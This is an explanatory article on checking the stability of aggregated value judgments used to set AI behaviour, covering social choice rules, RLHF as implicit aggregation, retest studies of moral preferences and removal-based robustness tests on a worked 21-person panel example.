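# Evaluating aggregated value judgments without ground truth through stability and robustness checks

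## Aggregated value judgments and the lack of a correct answer to check them against

Developers of AI systems have to decide how a system should behave when people disagree about what good behaviour is. For example, they have to decide whether a chatbot should take sides on a political question, or write one-sided campaign material for a user who asks for it. One way to decide is to ask many people and combine their answers into a single verdict. These people are *panelists*, and together they form a *panel*. The complete list of their judgments is the *profile*. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns a profile into one collective result, the *aggregate*, which can be a winner, a ranking, a score or a set of principles. Once developers train or instruct an AI system to follow the aggregate, it becomes the system's *value target*.

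Aggregated value judgments have no *ground truth*, meaning a correct answer, known independently of the panel, against which to score them. Someone can weigh an ox to see how far off a crowd's guess was, but there is no comparable way to check a panel's conclusion that a chatbot should decline to write campaign material. Researchers can still test how stable such a verdict is by leaving out some panelists, redrawing the panel, changing the aggregation rule or repeating the exercise with other people, and seeing each time whether the verdict changes. A stable verdict is not necessarily right, and the central question of the subject is how much a verdict's stability indicates about whether it is right.

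### From individual judgments to a standard for an AI system

Most of the terms here come from *social choice theory*, the mathematical study of combining many people's preferences into one decision. A developer who wants to apply it to a chatbot first has to choose what to ask people. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, list the main formats: picking the better of two answers, ranking several, approving or disapproving, rating on a numerical scale, and commenting in free text. They want feedback to be natural for people to give, informative about what people value, and usable in training, but these goals can conflict. Free-text comments may be natural and informative but not usable in training, at least with the methods of 2024. Asking people to sort answers alphabetically would be easy and produce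 usable data, but it would reveal nothing about their values.

In OpenAI's survey *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of up to 20 prompts, then rated criteria for a good answer, such as giving both sides of an argument, on a scale from −10 to 10. Participants could also add their own criteria. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) instead had 1,002 American adults vote on proposed general rules for a chatbot and turned the widely supported ones into a written document for training.

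The developer then needs a rule for aggregating the judgments, though in the most common training method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), nobody has to choose one consciously. Annotators compare pairs of answers from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and developers pool the comparisons. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) explains that developers use these comparisons to train the language model either directly or through a *reward model*, a second program that learns to predict how desirable people will find a given answer. With a reward model, developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores, and add a penalty that keeps it from changing too much from its original version.

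This process reduces a thousand conflicting opinions to one number per answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as an implicit act of social choice, and Conitzer and colleagues call it "rather intransparent or flawed". In one remedy they propose, several people rank the same answers, an explicitly chosen rule combines their rankings, and only the collective ranking is used to train the reward model.

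The other common way to give a system values is to train it to follow a written set of principles, often called a *constitution*. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that a constitution is itself the product of aggregating preferences over principles, so the same problem arises in choosing the principles. In practice, few people's preferences go into it. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) describes the 84-page constitution that the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026 for its model Claude, and the code of conduct that Microsoft published that September. Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers. One of them, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that the company openly disclaims what makes a document a constitution in the law-school sense, which is that it flows from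 the governed. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, observe that a small number of decision-makers still make many of the consequential design choices across AI development.

Public panels have so far influenced such documents indirectly. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the rankings from the company's survey with those of a model instructed to apply its written standard, the Model Spec. The two agreed about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI's researchers turned some of the disagreements into proposed amendments, and internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. The panel's aggregate was therefore evidence for the reviewers' decision, and its stability matters to the outcome only as far as they relied on it.

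### Why there is no answer key

Much of machine learning relies on human judgments that can be checked against an answer key. Unofficial Google Data Science's blog post *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* gives the example of people who label whether a picture shows a guitar. Their accuracy is measured with "golden data", items that already have a reference label, often from experts. A labeller's error rate is the share of golden items they get wrong. The key is imperfect, according to the post, because experts also make mistakes and may disagree over whether a Lego figure's toy instrument counts as a guitar.

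Still, an expert can settle the correct label for most photographs, and labellers who hear the answer will usually accept it. It is hard to name anyone who could settle whether chatbots should write political persuasion. A political scientist could tell the panel how well such texts work on voters, but her own ranking of the options would count as one more ranking rather than the correct answer.

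RLHF still treats questions of value as if they had correct answers. According to Conitzer and colleagues, its methods assume that human preferences reflect a ground-truth reward function, apart from some noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this assumption makes annotators interchangeable and turns a conflict between two of them into measurement error. If a panel splits 11 to 10, for example, the assumption implies that at least ten members are wrong. The approach has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree, which is also where the assumption does the least harm. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* that it "may be fundamentally flawed" for settings with legitimate differences of opinion, in which they include AI alignment.

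The simplest reason to think an aggregated value judgment has no correct answer is that two people can agree on every relevant fact and still rank the options differently. One may care more about a user's freedom to say what he likes, and the other about voters whom somebody is trying to manipulate. Neither has made a mistake that a third person could point to. Parts of a value judgment can still have correct answers, however. Conitzer and colleagues distinguish voting to settle facts, where a large literature suggests that pooling diverse opinions improves accuracy, from aggregating preferences. Questions put to panels tend to mix the two. For example, a panelist may have to judge whether automated persuasion would shift many votes, which is a difficult factual question, and whether a shift of that size justifies a refusal, which is a question of value. Her ranking reflects both answers,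 but it can't be used to tell which one determined the order.

Moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts independent of what people think, will object that one of the rankings may be correct. Even if one is, it can't serve as a standard for checking the others, because philosophers dispute whether such facts exist, and those who believe in them have no agreed procedure for identifying them. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Huang and colleagues cite, concludes that the practical task is to find principles that people widely hold to be fair, and that the search for the true moral theory can be set aside. This changes the target to one that depends partly on agreement among people, which a realist need not accept.

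Perhaps the right standard is what the public would think on reflection, after time, information and argument. That standard may have a correct answer, but nobody observes it. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged answers in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and that better methods would allow more time for deliberation. The company also didn't take its proposed amendments back to the participants to ask whether it had understood them. Doing so would have provided a limited ground truth, namely whether these participants endorsed these amendments, but it still wouldn't have shown what they would think after reflection. Another option is to correct the answers for known biases. Conitzer and colleagues doubt that this is safe. They ask whether the "true" values behind the biased answers correspond to anything real, and whether someone could abuse the correction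 to remove inconvenient feedback.

Even with a clear definition of the right answer, a panel's votes may not be enough to identify it. Suppose the best answer is the one that brings the panelists the greatest total benefit, and 11 panelists prefer one answer while 10 prefer another. If each of the 11 gains 1 unit from getting their way and each of the 10 loses 5, the majority's answer does 39 units of net harm. If the 11 gain 5 each and the 10 lose 1 each, it does 45 units of net good. The votes are the same in both cases. Halpern and colleagues state the general result that one can always construct two populations that produce the same comparison data but differ in total welfare, except under a special linear assumption about how strength of preference translates into choices.

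Some predictions based on aggregated value judgments can be tested in the ordinary way. In a follow-up study with 982 participants, Hitzig and colleagues asked whether scores computed from the survey's criteria could predict how people would rank new answers. The answer with the higher score won a little over 60 per cent of individual comparisons. The scores did better against the crowd's combined ranking, putting about three in four pairs in the same order. However, that ranking is itself an aggregate, which the researchers built by averaging the positions people gave to each answer. They state that other prompts, populations and aggregation choices would give other scores, and that they do not aim to describe "a single correct answer".

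### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, *reliability* is the extent to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, and *validity* is the extent to which a measurement captures what its users want it to capture. Unofficial Google Data Science defines validity causally, as the extent to which variation in the attribute causes variation in the readings.

The blog gives the example of a bathroom scale that shows the same figure every time a given person steps on it, and whose owner believes it measures height. The readings are perfectly reliable, but they measure the wrong thing, even if tall people tend to be heavier. If the readings varied, averaging ten of them would make the result more reliable, but the owner would still be no closer to knowing how tall anyone is. Reliability therefore does not guarantee validity, but it sets an upper limit on it, because an instrument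 whose readings vary widely at random cannot measure anything well.

Researchers would usually check the validity of an aggregate by comparing it with golden data, but value judgments have none. They can still measure reliability, because repeating the process doesn't require a correct answer. Reliability is different from agreement within the panel. If the public splits 60 to 40 on a question, random panels of 1,000 people will show a majority on the same side practically every time, so the collective result is reliable even though the people disagree sharply. Labellers can also agree with each other on a wrong answer.

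An aggregation rule can easily be reliable without being valid. Berker and colleagues propose choosing the rule whose output would change least if someone collected the data again. A rule that ignores the panel and always returns the same ranking would meet this criterion best, but it has no validity under the causal definition because changes in people's values would not affect its result. Berker and colleagues exclude it by admitting only rules that treat all options alike and all panelists alike, a requirement that does not come from the idea of consistency.

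### A panel of 21

A small invented example lets readers follow the checks by hand. A panel of 21 people considers what an assistant should do when a user asks it to write a piece of political persuasion. The assistant can decline (option A), set out several sides of the issue (option B), or write the text as asked (option C). People disagree about such cases in reality too, and political content was among the areas where OpenAI found gaps between its participants' views and its Model Spec. The panelists rank the options as follows.

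| Number of panelists | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A | B | C |
| 7 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |

*Plurality* counts first choices only. A has 8, C has 7 and B has 6, so the assistant should decline.

*Instant runoff* also starts from first choices, but it eliminates the option with the fewest and transfers those ballots to their next choice. Here B is eliminated, and of its six supporters, two rank A second and four rank C second. The final count is 11 for C and 10 for A, so under this rule the assistant should write the text.

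The *Borda count* gives an option 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each third. B gets 12 points from its six first places and 15 from being everyone else's second choice, for a total of 27. A and C get 18 each. The assistant should set out several sides.

*Pairwise majority* takes the options two at a time and elects the one that beats each of the others. B beats A by 13 to 8 and beats C by 14 to 7, so B wins again. (C beats A by 11 to 10. In some profiles no option beats all the others, and this rule then elects nobody.)

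Each of the three options has now won under some respectable rule, with the panelists' rankings unchanged. A has the most first-place rankings, but 11 of the 21 panelists rank it last. Only six panelists rank B first, but none rank it last. Deciding which of these facts should weigh more requires a further value judgment, which the profile doesn't settle.

The Borda count matters here because ordinary reward models reproduce its ranking. The standard way to train one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that people prefer *x* to *y* with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))), which approaches 1 as *x*'s lead in score grows. Halpern and colleagues present a proof that, with unlimited comparisons and a score for each answer that can vary independently, the fitted scores rank the answers exactly as the Borda count does. This happens because, at the best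 fit, each answer's average predicted chance of winning equals its average observed share of wins, which is its Borda score on another scale.

On the panel of 21, with every panelist comparing every pair, B wins 27 of its 42 individual comparisons, or 64 per cent, while A and C win 18 of 42 each. The fitted scores therefore put B above the other two by ln(27/15), about 0.59, and leave A and C level, even though C has a one-vote majority over A. Many developers first reduce each pair to a single label, the majority's choice. This step looks like data cleaning, but here it would change the collective ranking by putting C above A. According to Halpern and colleagues, it turns the procedure into the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. B wins two, C wins one and A wins none.

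The language model's behaviour then depends on how strongly the developers train it towards high scores. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where β is the strength of that training, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the three answers start out equally likely, the same 21 rankings lead the assistant to choose B about 47 per cent of the time with β = 1 and about 90 per cent of the time with β = 5.

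### Four checks that need no correct answer

A *removal test* recomputes the aggregate without one or more panelists to check whether the result depends on a few people. The *bootstrap* draws many new panels from the observed one, with replacement, so that some panelists appear several times and others not at all. It estimates how much the aggregate would vary with who happened to be on the panel. Changing the aggregation rule while keeping the profile fixed shows whether the verdict comes from the panelists' judgments or from the method of combining them. An *independent panel* shares no members with the first and answers the same question without knowing the first panel's result. This tests whether the verdict stays the same with new people, recruitment and data collection.

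## Choosing what should stay the same, and measuring how steady single answers are

Each of these checks compares one aggregate with another, so a researcher first has to decide which part of the aggregate should stay the same. Suppose one of the two panelists who ranked the options B-A-C returns the next day and ranks them B-C-A. Under the Borda count, A falls from 18 points to 17 and C rises from 18 to 19. B still wins with 27, but the full ranking changes because A and C no longer tie.

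Which of these matters depends on how the developer will use the aggregate. An assistant that follows the winning option will behave as before, but a reward model trained on the whole ranking will now learn to score C above A. The developer might instead need a shortlist if human reviewers will make the final choice, a mean score if panelists gave ratings, or a set of principles for a written constitution. Some outputs change much more easily than others. Under plurality, A leads C by 8 first choices to 7, so a single A supporter who switches to C changes the winner but moves each option's share of the vote by less than five percentage points.

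### What counts as a change, and for whom

How steady answers look depends on what counts as a change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart. For each dilemma, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. On average, 49 per cent gave a different rating the second time, but only 14 per cent crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not".

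A researcher who picks the definition after seeing these figures can report whichever suits her, which can mislead even if she is honest. If she tests five independent outputs, each with an even chance of surviving, at least one will survive 97 per cent of the time. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong built their study around reversals across the midpoint, and used them to set their sample size before analysing any data. The wording and format of the question also need to be fixed in advance. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies with 719 participants in which the act that people judged more moral could change with how the researchers asked.

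How much change is tolerable depends on the stakes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that measuring to the nearest centimetre is good enough for a garden shed but not for a spaceship. For the persuasion panel, a developer might require the same winner in 95 of 100 repeats and ignore the order of the losers. The threshold is a matter of judgment, but she should set it before she knows whether her verdict meets it.

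She also has to say which population the panel stands for. In the persuasion case, it could be the users who request such texts or the voters who will read them, and these groups may well disagree. A different verdict from a second panel in another country counts against a claim about people in general, but not a claim about one country's voters.

### The distance between two rankings

When the output is a full ranking, a standard measure of change is the *Kendall tau distance*, which counts the pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite order. Berker and colleagues, who use it to choose between aggregation rules, add half a point for every pair that is tied in at least one of the rankings:

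distance = (pairs in opposite order) + ½ × (pairs tied in either ranking)

On the panel of 21, the Borda count puts B first and ties A and C. Suppose a second panel's result is C-B-A. Both rankings put B above A, which adds nothing to the distance between them. They put B and C in opposite orders, which adds 1. A and C tie in the first ranking but not in the second, which adds ½. The total distance is 1.5, out of a maximum of 3 for three options. Two randomly drawn rankings without ties would also be 1.5 apart on average, so this would be a poor result for a stability check.

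The distance gives every pair equal weight. B-A-C is one point from both A-B-C and B-C-A, but only the change to A-B-C would affect what an assistant does if it follows the winner. Researchers who care mainly about the winner should therefore report it separately.

The more common way to handle ties, set out in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019), adds half a point to the distance between two rankings for each pair that only one of them ties, and nothing for a pair that both tie. Half a point is the smallest penalty that makes this version a proper distance, according to *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019). With a smaller penalty, going from A-B to B-A by way of a tie would be shorter than going directly. Berker and colleagues add the half point even when both rankings tie the pair, which oddly puts a ranking containing a tie at some distance from itself. They accept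 this because otherwise a rule that always declared every option tied would look perfectly consistent.

### Written principles and the stability of vagueness

Comparing two sets of written principles is harder, because someone has to decide which principles mean the same thing. Suppose one run of an exercise produces "Do not help anyone deceive voters" and another produces "Avoid writing misleading campaign material". The first also covers a private message to a neighbour, and the second sounds more like advice than a ban. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether these are the same principle.

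A sensible procedure is to hide which run each principle came from, ask at least two readers to match the principles independently, and report how often the readers agree. Software that scores wording similarity can suggest matches, but it may pair "Help users write political persuasion" with "Do not help users write political persuasion" because they share nearly all their words.

The result can depend on how strictly readers match principles between runs. Say the first run yields 8 principles and the second 10. If strict readers find 6 matches, the runs share 6 of 12 distinct principles, an overlap of 50 per cent. If lenient readers find 8 matches, the runs share 8 of 10, an overlap of 80 per cent. Readers therefore need a written standard for a match before they start.

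Even a perfect match may be of little use, because a principle can pass every check and still be too vague to guide the assistant. All 21 panelists could endorse "Be helpful and fair". Removing panelists or redrawing the panel would not change a unanimous result, and any reasonable voting rule would adopt the principle. A second panel would probably endorse it too. But a supporter of A can say that fairness means refusing to help one side manipulate voters, a supporter of B that it means presenting several sides, and a supporter of C that it means writing the text for any party that asks.

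Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe the same problem among people who rate chatbot answers. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each can apply her own reading consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the problem. The researchers recommend other tools, such as interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria and testing statistically whether an item works differently in different groups.

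Rankings can also gain stability by allowing ties. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) treats ties as a source of robustness because a result that leaves several orders open is harder for an attacker to shift. However, somebody still has to break the tie when the system acts.

One remedy is to test the verdicts that a principle yields on concrete cases. The researcher chooses, say, 20 requests in advance. People who don't know which run produced which principles then apply each set to every request and record "decline", "set out several sides", "write it" or "no verdict". The researcher reports how many cases each set settles and how often two sets settle a case the same way. Counting "no verdict" as half a disagreement, even when both sets give it, serves the same purpose as the half point for ties. Comparing verdicts also reduces the dependence on matching principles by meaning,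 because two differently worded principles that lead to the same verdicts can count as equivalent for those cases.

Some principles are deliberately vague, since people who disagree about cases may sincerely agree on a general aim and prefer to leave its application to someone's judgment. In that case, the panel's stable, unanimous agreement supports only the aim, not the interpreter's decision to write or refuse a particular campaign text.

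### Asking the same people again

A panelist's ranking may change over time. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same moral questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They recruited participants through the online platform Prolific and asked them which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in weight, number of elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, years of life gained from the transplant and hours they could work afterwards.

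Each session had 60 pairs. Six appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. The researchers designed three of the six to be easy and three to divide people. They analysed everyone who answered at least half the questions, which left 19 of 30 participants in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second.

Their measure of stability is the share of times a person, shown the same pair repeatedly, chose the patient she chose more often, so it can't fall below 50 per cent. On the easy pairs it was at least 99 per cent. On the three divisive pairs in the larger study it was 86 to 88 per cent, so people departed from their usual answer 12 to 14 per cent of the time. The corresponding range in the smaller study was 5 to 10 per cent. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study never changed an answer to a repeated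 pair.

Carelessness explains little of this. Participants in the larger study had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2 per cent of trials. They also took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds for one pair, compared with 9.1 seconds when they chose as usual. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain it well either, because one easy pair differed on all five features and answers to it were still 99 per cent stable.

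The best-supported explanation is that people waver when a decision is close. The researchers used each participant's answers to estimate how much weight she gave to every feature, then used those weights to calculate a priority score for each patient. On the divisive pairs, participants whose scores for the two patients were further apart gave steadier answers (a rank correlation of 0.54). The researchers don't claim to have shown what causes the reversals.

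They also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, models from two sessions by the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of pairs, and models from two different people agreed on about 73 per cent. The 80 per cent figure understates how consistent people are, because models fitted to sessions simulated from a perfectly fixed set of rules agreed on only 89 per cent. Imperfect fitting therefore accounts for about half of the apparent self-disagreement.

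*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, confirms the main pattern in 404 people who completed three to five sessions on similar kidney choices. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. These participants were unusually persistent, though, since most of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks dropped out before a third session.

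These percentages and the 14 per cent of reversals in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study measure different things. Someone who departs from her usual answer 14 per cent of the time gives conflicting answers on two random occasions 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). For her answers to conflict 14 per cent of the time, she would need to depart from her usual answer only about 8 per cent of the time.

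The most direct evidence on AI answers is a small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user. Ten participants compared pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9 per cent where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6 per cent where they had called it slightly better. Participants could also answer "about the same", so the other 32 per cent may not all be reversals. The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences, which makes the test data steadier but leaves out the close calls.

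### What unsteady answers do to the aggregate

Suppose each person has one true answer to a yes-or-no question and gives the opposite answer with probability *e*, independently of everyone else. If a share *p* truly favours an option, the observed share is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

With *p* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.1, this is 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58, so a true 60–40 split appears as 58–42. The lead is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, which shrinks it from 20 points to 16. The same side stays ahead as long as *e* is below one half, and in a panel of 1,000 people, slips at this rate would almost never reverse the majority.

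Inconsistent individual answers are much more likely to change the result when a small panel has a close vote. On the panel of 21, C beats A by 11 to 10. If each panelist has a 10 per cent chance of reversing her order of A and C, a repeat vote by the same people will favour A about 37 per cent of the time. So if a check overturns C's majority in a third of repeats, these reversals alone could explain it. Tolerances should allow for this much variation.

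Boerstler and colleagues report one divisive pair in which participants chose patient A in 52.9 per cent of all responses, but departed from their own usual choices almost 14 per cent of the time. They conclude that it is hard to be certain A is the dominant choice. That is reasonable with 52 people, but if symmetrical slips were the only problem, they would make A's lead look too small, and A's true share would be about 54 per cent.

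Slips that favour one side are more dangerous. For example, 45 per cent might truly prefer A and 55 per cent prefer C, but A always appears first on the screen. If 10 per cent of A's supporters slip and 30 per cent of C's do, A receives 40.5 + 16.5 = 57 per cent, and a larger panel would only make this wrong result more stable.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency in two datasets of human feedback skews in particular directions. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority judgment of whether content was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Noise may not explain all of these changes, because the inconsistent annotators could also have held different values from the others, and removing their ratings also removes their views.

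### Slips, indifference and changes of mind

Decision researchers estimate the error rate, *e*, from repeated answers using *true-and-error models*, which treat each observed choice as a true preference plus an independent error. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* (Fisher, Larue and Schmidt, 2025) applies one to repeated choices between gambles. If 18 per cent of panelists give different answers on two occasions and nobody's true preference has changed, then 2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.18 and *e* is 10 per cent. The researcher can then correct an observed share of 0.58 for these errors, which gives an estimated true share of (0.58 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.6.

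This correction assumes that everyone has a preference. Suppose instead that 50 of 100 panelists firmly favour an option, 30 firmly oppose it, and 20 don't care and choose at random. The expected result is 60–40 every time, although ten people, on average, change their answer between two rounds. The aggregate is steady but doesn't show that a fifth of the panel has no view. Offering "no preference" as an answer would reveal this. Boerstler and colleagues note that someone who is indifferent may be following a consistent strategy even when her answers vary. They add that the patients are not indifferent to who gets the kidney, so a system that imitates an indifferent person's choices still needs a defensible way to break the tie.

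A third round can help distinguish slips from real changes of mind, because a real change should last. Suppose someone's answer changes between the first two rounds. If the panel is evenly divided and people only slip, the third answer matches the second about half the time, because either of the first two answers is equally likely to have been the slip. After a real change, it should match about 90 per cent of the time if *e* is 10 per cent. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's third round, people who had changed a judgment once were more likely than others to change it again. Only 16 per cent of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Most of the instability in that study therefore looks more like slips or indecision than reconsideration.

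The time between answers also helps distinguish slips from drifting preferences, because drift produces more mismatches as the gap grows, while pure slips should be equally common after ten minutes and after a week. In the snack-choice experiment in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, people were more likely to repeat a choice when the two presentations were close together, even within one session. Keswani and colleagues found a similar but weak effect over days in the models they fitted to kidney choices.

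Drift alone doesn't show that anyone has reconsidered. Some participants in Keswani and colleagues' study relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a developer should use their later answers, or they may have grown tired, in which case the earlier ones are better. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that future studies should also ask people for their reasons.

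## Removing panelists one by one and in small groups

The verdict may depend on a handful of panelists, even if every panelist would give the same ranking again tomorrow. The simplest test for this is *leave-one-out*. The researcher removes one panelist, recomputes the aggregate from everyone else's judgments, records whether it changed, and puts the panelist back before removing the next. A panel of 1,000 people needs 1,000 recomputations, which take little time with an ordinary voting rule.

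On the panel of 21, four calculations are enough, because panelists with the same ranking are interchangeable.

| Panelist removed | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda points (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 8 A-B-C | A and C tie, 7–7 | C beats A, 11–9 | 16, 26, 18 |
| One of the 7 C-B-A | A wins | B and C tie for elimination, 6–6 | 18, 26, 16 |
| One of the 2 B-A-C | A wins | C beats A, 11–9 | 17, 25, 18 |
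| One of the 4 B-C-A | A wins | A and C tie in the final, 10–10 | 18, 25, 17 |

Of the 21 removals, 8 produce a tie under plurality and 11 do under instant runoff. In seven of those 11, B and C tie for elimination. Eliminating C makes B the winner, but eliminating B leaves A and C tied. In all 21 cases, B wins under Borda by at least 7 points and keeps its pairwise majorities over A and C.

None of these removals produces a different outright winner, so the result depends on how the researcher treats ties. Under plurality, A wins after every removal if she breaks ties alphabetically, but loses after eight of them if she breaks ties against the current winner. Counting ties separately is safer. In the full Borda ranking, any single removal breaks the tie between A and C, so the ranking always changes, even though the winner stays the same.

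### The smallest group that changes the verdict

A verdict can survive every single removal and still depend on two people. *Worst-case removal* means finding the smallest set of panelists whose removal changes the aggregate. For the panel of 21, the sets that elect a new winner are these:

| Rule | Winner | Fewest removals | Who leaves | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | 2 | Two A-B-C | C |
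| Instant runoff | C | 2 | Two C-B-A | B |
| Instant runoff | C | 2 | Two B-C-A, or one B-C-A and one C-B-A | A |
| Borda | B | 6 | All four B-C-A and any two of the C-B-A and B-A-C panelists | A |
| Pairwise majority | B | 6 | Any six of the 13 who rank B above A | A |

Removing two panelists can make either A or B the instant-runoff winner. If two C-B-A panelists leave, C has five first choices and is eliminated first, and B then beats A by 11 to 8. If two B-C-A panelists leave, B is still eliminated first, but A then beats C by 10 to 9.

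Under Borda, B leads A by 9 points. Each B-C-A panelist contributes 2 points to that lead, and each C-B-A or B-A-C panelist contributes 1. Removing the four B-C-A panelists and two of the 1-point contributors takes away 10 points, which puts A ahead by one. Under pairwise majority, removing six panelists who prefer B to A turns B's 13–8 majority into a 7–8 loss. Five removals would produce a tie under either rule, and it takes eight for C to replace B as the winner.

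Changing the winner from B to A takes at least six removals under both rules, but B is safer under Borda. Of the 54,264 ways to remove six of the 21 panelists, 1,716 (about 3 per cent) make A the winner under pairwise majority, while only 36 (less than 0.1 per cent) do so under Borda. Worst-case removal shows whether any set of removals would change the winner, but not how likely those panelists are to be missing.

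Election researchers more often count changed votes than removals. *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2015) defines the *margin of victory* as the smallest number of changed votes that alters the outcome. For the panel of 21, the margin is one under plurality and instant runoff, and three under Borda and pairwise majority. Each margin is half the removal figure because a changed ballot can take support from one option and give it to another. Counting changed votes is suited to checking the effect of slips or recording errors, while counting removals is suited to checking the effect of who was on the panel.

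Leave-one-out can also make a winner look safer even though removing a few more panelists would change the result. If one panelist who ranks the options A-B-C leaves, C's lead over A in the instant-runoff final grows from one vote to two. But if three such panelists leave, A has five first choices, B six and C seven. A is then eliminated first, its remaining supporters transfer to B, and B beats C by 11 to 7.

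Those three panelists rank C last, yet C wins only if they take part. *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections* (2024) describes cases like this, in which adding ballots that rank an option last turns it from a loser into a winner. Borda and other rules that give fixed points for each position can't produce this paradox. In the more general *no-show paradox*, a group of voters gets a result it prefers by not voting. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) includes an example in which 35 voters would have done better by abstaining.

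The paradox can be common when options lie along a single line, as in the 21-person example, where B lies between A and C. In simulations for *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* (2026), its frequency could exceed 95 per cent with 8 to 10 options. A researcher who uses instant runoff should therefore check which option replaces the winner, as well as how many removals it takes to change the result. If removing C's opponents makes C lose, then C won because they took part, and she can't describe that win as what they wanted.

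*Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) defines *participation* as the requirement that no voter ever prefers the result without her ballot to the result with it. Leave-one-out compares these same two results. Running it on one set of ballots can reveal a violation, but can't show that the rule never violates participation.

### Searching a large dataset

Finding the worst case on a small panel is easy. The panel of 21 has about two million subsets, but only 1,080 differ in how many people of each type they contain, so a computer can try them all. Computer scientists study this task as a form of *control by deleting voters*, which means removing as few voters as possible to affect an election. According to *Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming* (2014), there are efficient ways to find the deletions that unseat a winner under plurality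 and Borda. The problem is computationally hard for maximin, which scores each option by its worst pairwise result.

Trying every subset soon becomes impractical when each one requires refitting a statistical model. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate that there are more than a billion ways to remove 4 data points from 400, which would take over 33 years to check at one second per fit. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, estimate that even at a millionth of a second per fit, trying every set of 10 from 100 would take about 200 days, and every set of 11 about four and a half years.

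Broderick and her co-authors therefore propose an approximation, the *Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation*. It starts by giving every data point a weight of 1, so that removing a point means setting its weight to 0. The researcher then calculates how fast the result would change if she reduced one point's weight slightly. This rate is the point's *influence*, and calculus gives it for every point without refitting the model. For a set of removed points, the approximation is

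new result ≈ original result − sum of the removed points' influences

To overturn a positive result, the analyst sorts the points by influence and removes those with the largest influence first until the estimate falls below zero. She then refits the model once without those points to check whether the result actually changes.

Under Borda, for example, B leads A by 9 points. Each B-C-A panelist has an influence of 2 on that lead, each C-B-A or B-A-C panelist has an influence of 1, and each A-B-C panelist has an influence of −1. Removing the panelists with the largest influence first lowers the lead by 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 10, so six removals are enough to put A ahead. The approximation is exact here because the lead is the sum of the panelists' contributions. In a fitted model such as Bradley–Terry, each removal also changes how much the remaining data points matter, so the refit is necessary.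 The method needs a result that varies smoothly with the weights, such as a score gap. The winner under instant runoff doesn't vary smoothly, because an elimination transfers ballots all at once.

If the refit changes the verdict, the researcher has proved that removing a small set can overturn it. If it doesn't, removing a different set still might. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, built datasets in which the method misses such sets. In one, 1,000 points follow a downward trend and one extreme point pulls the fitted line upward. The line passes so close to the extreme point that the point appears to fit well and has a low influence score, so the method removes an ordinary point instead.

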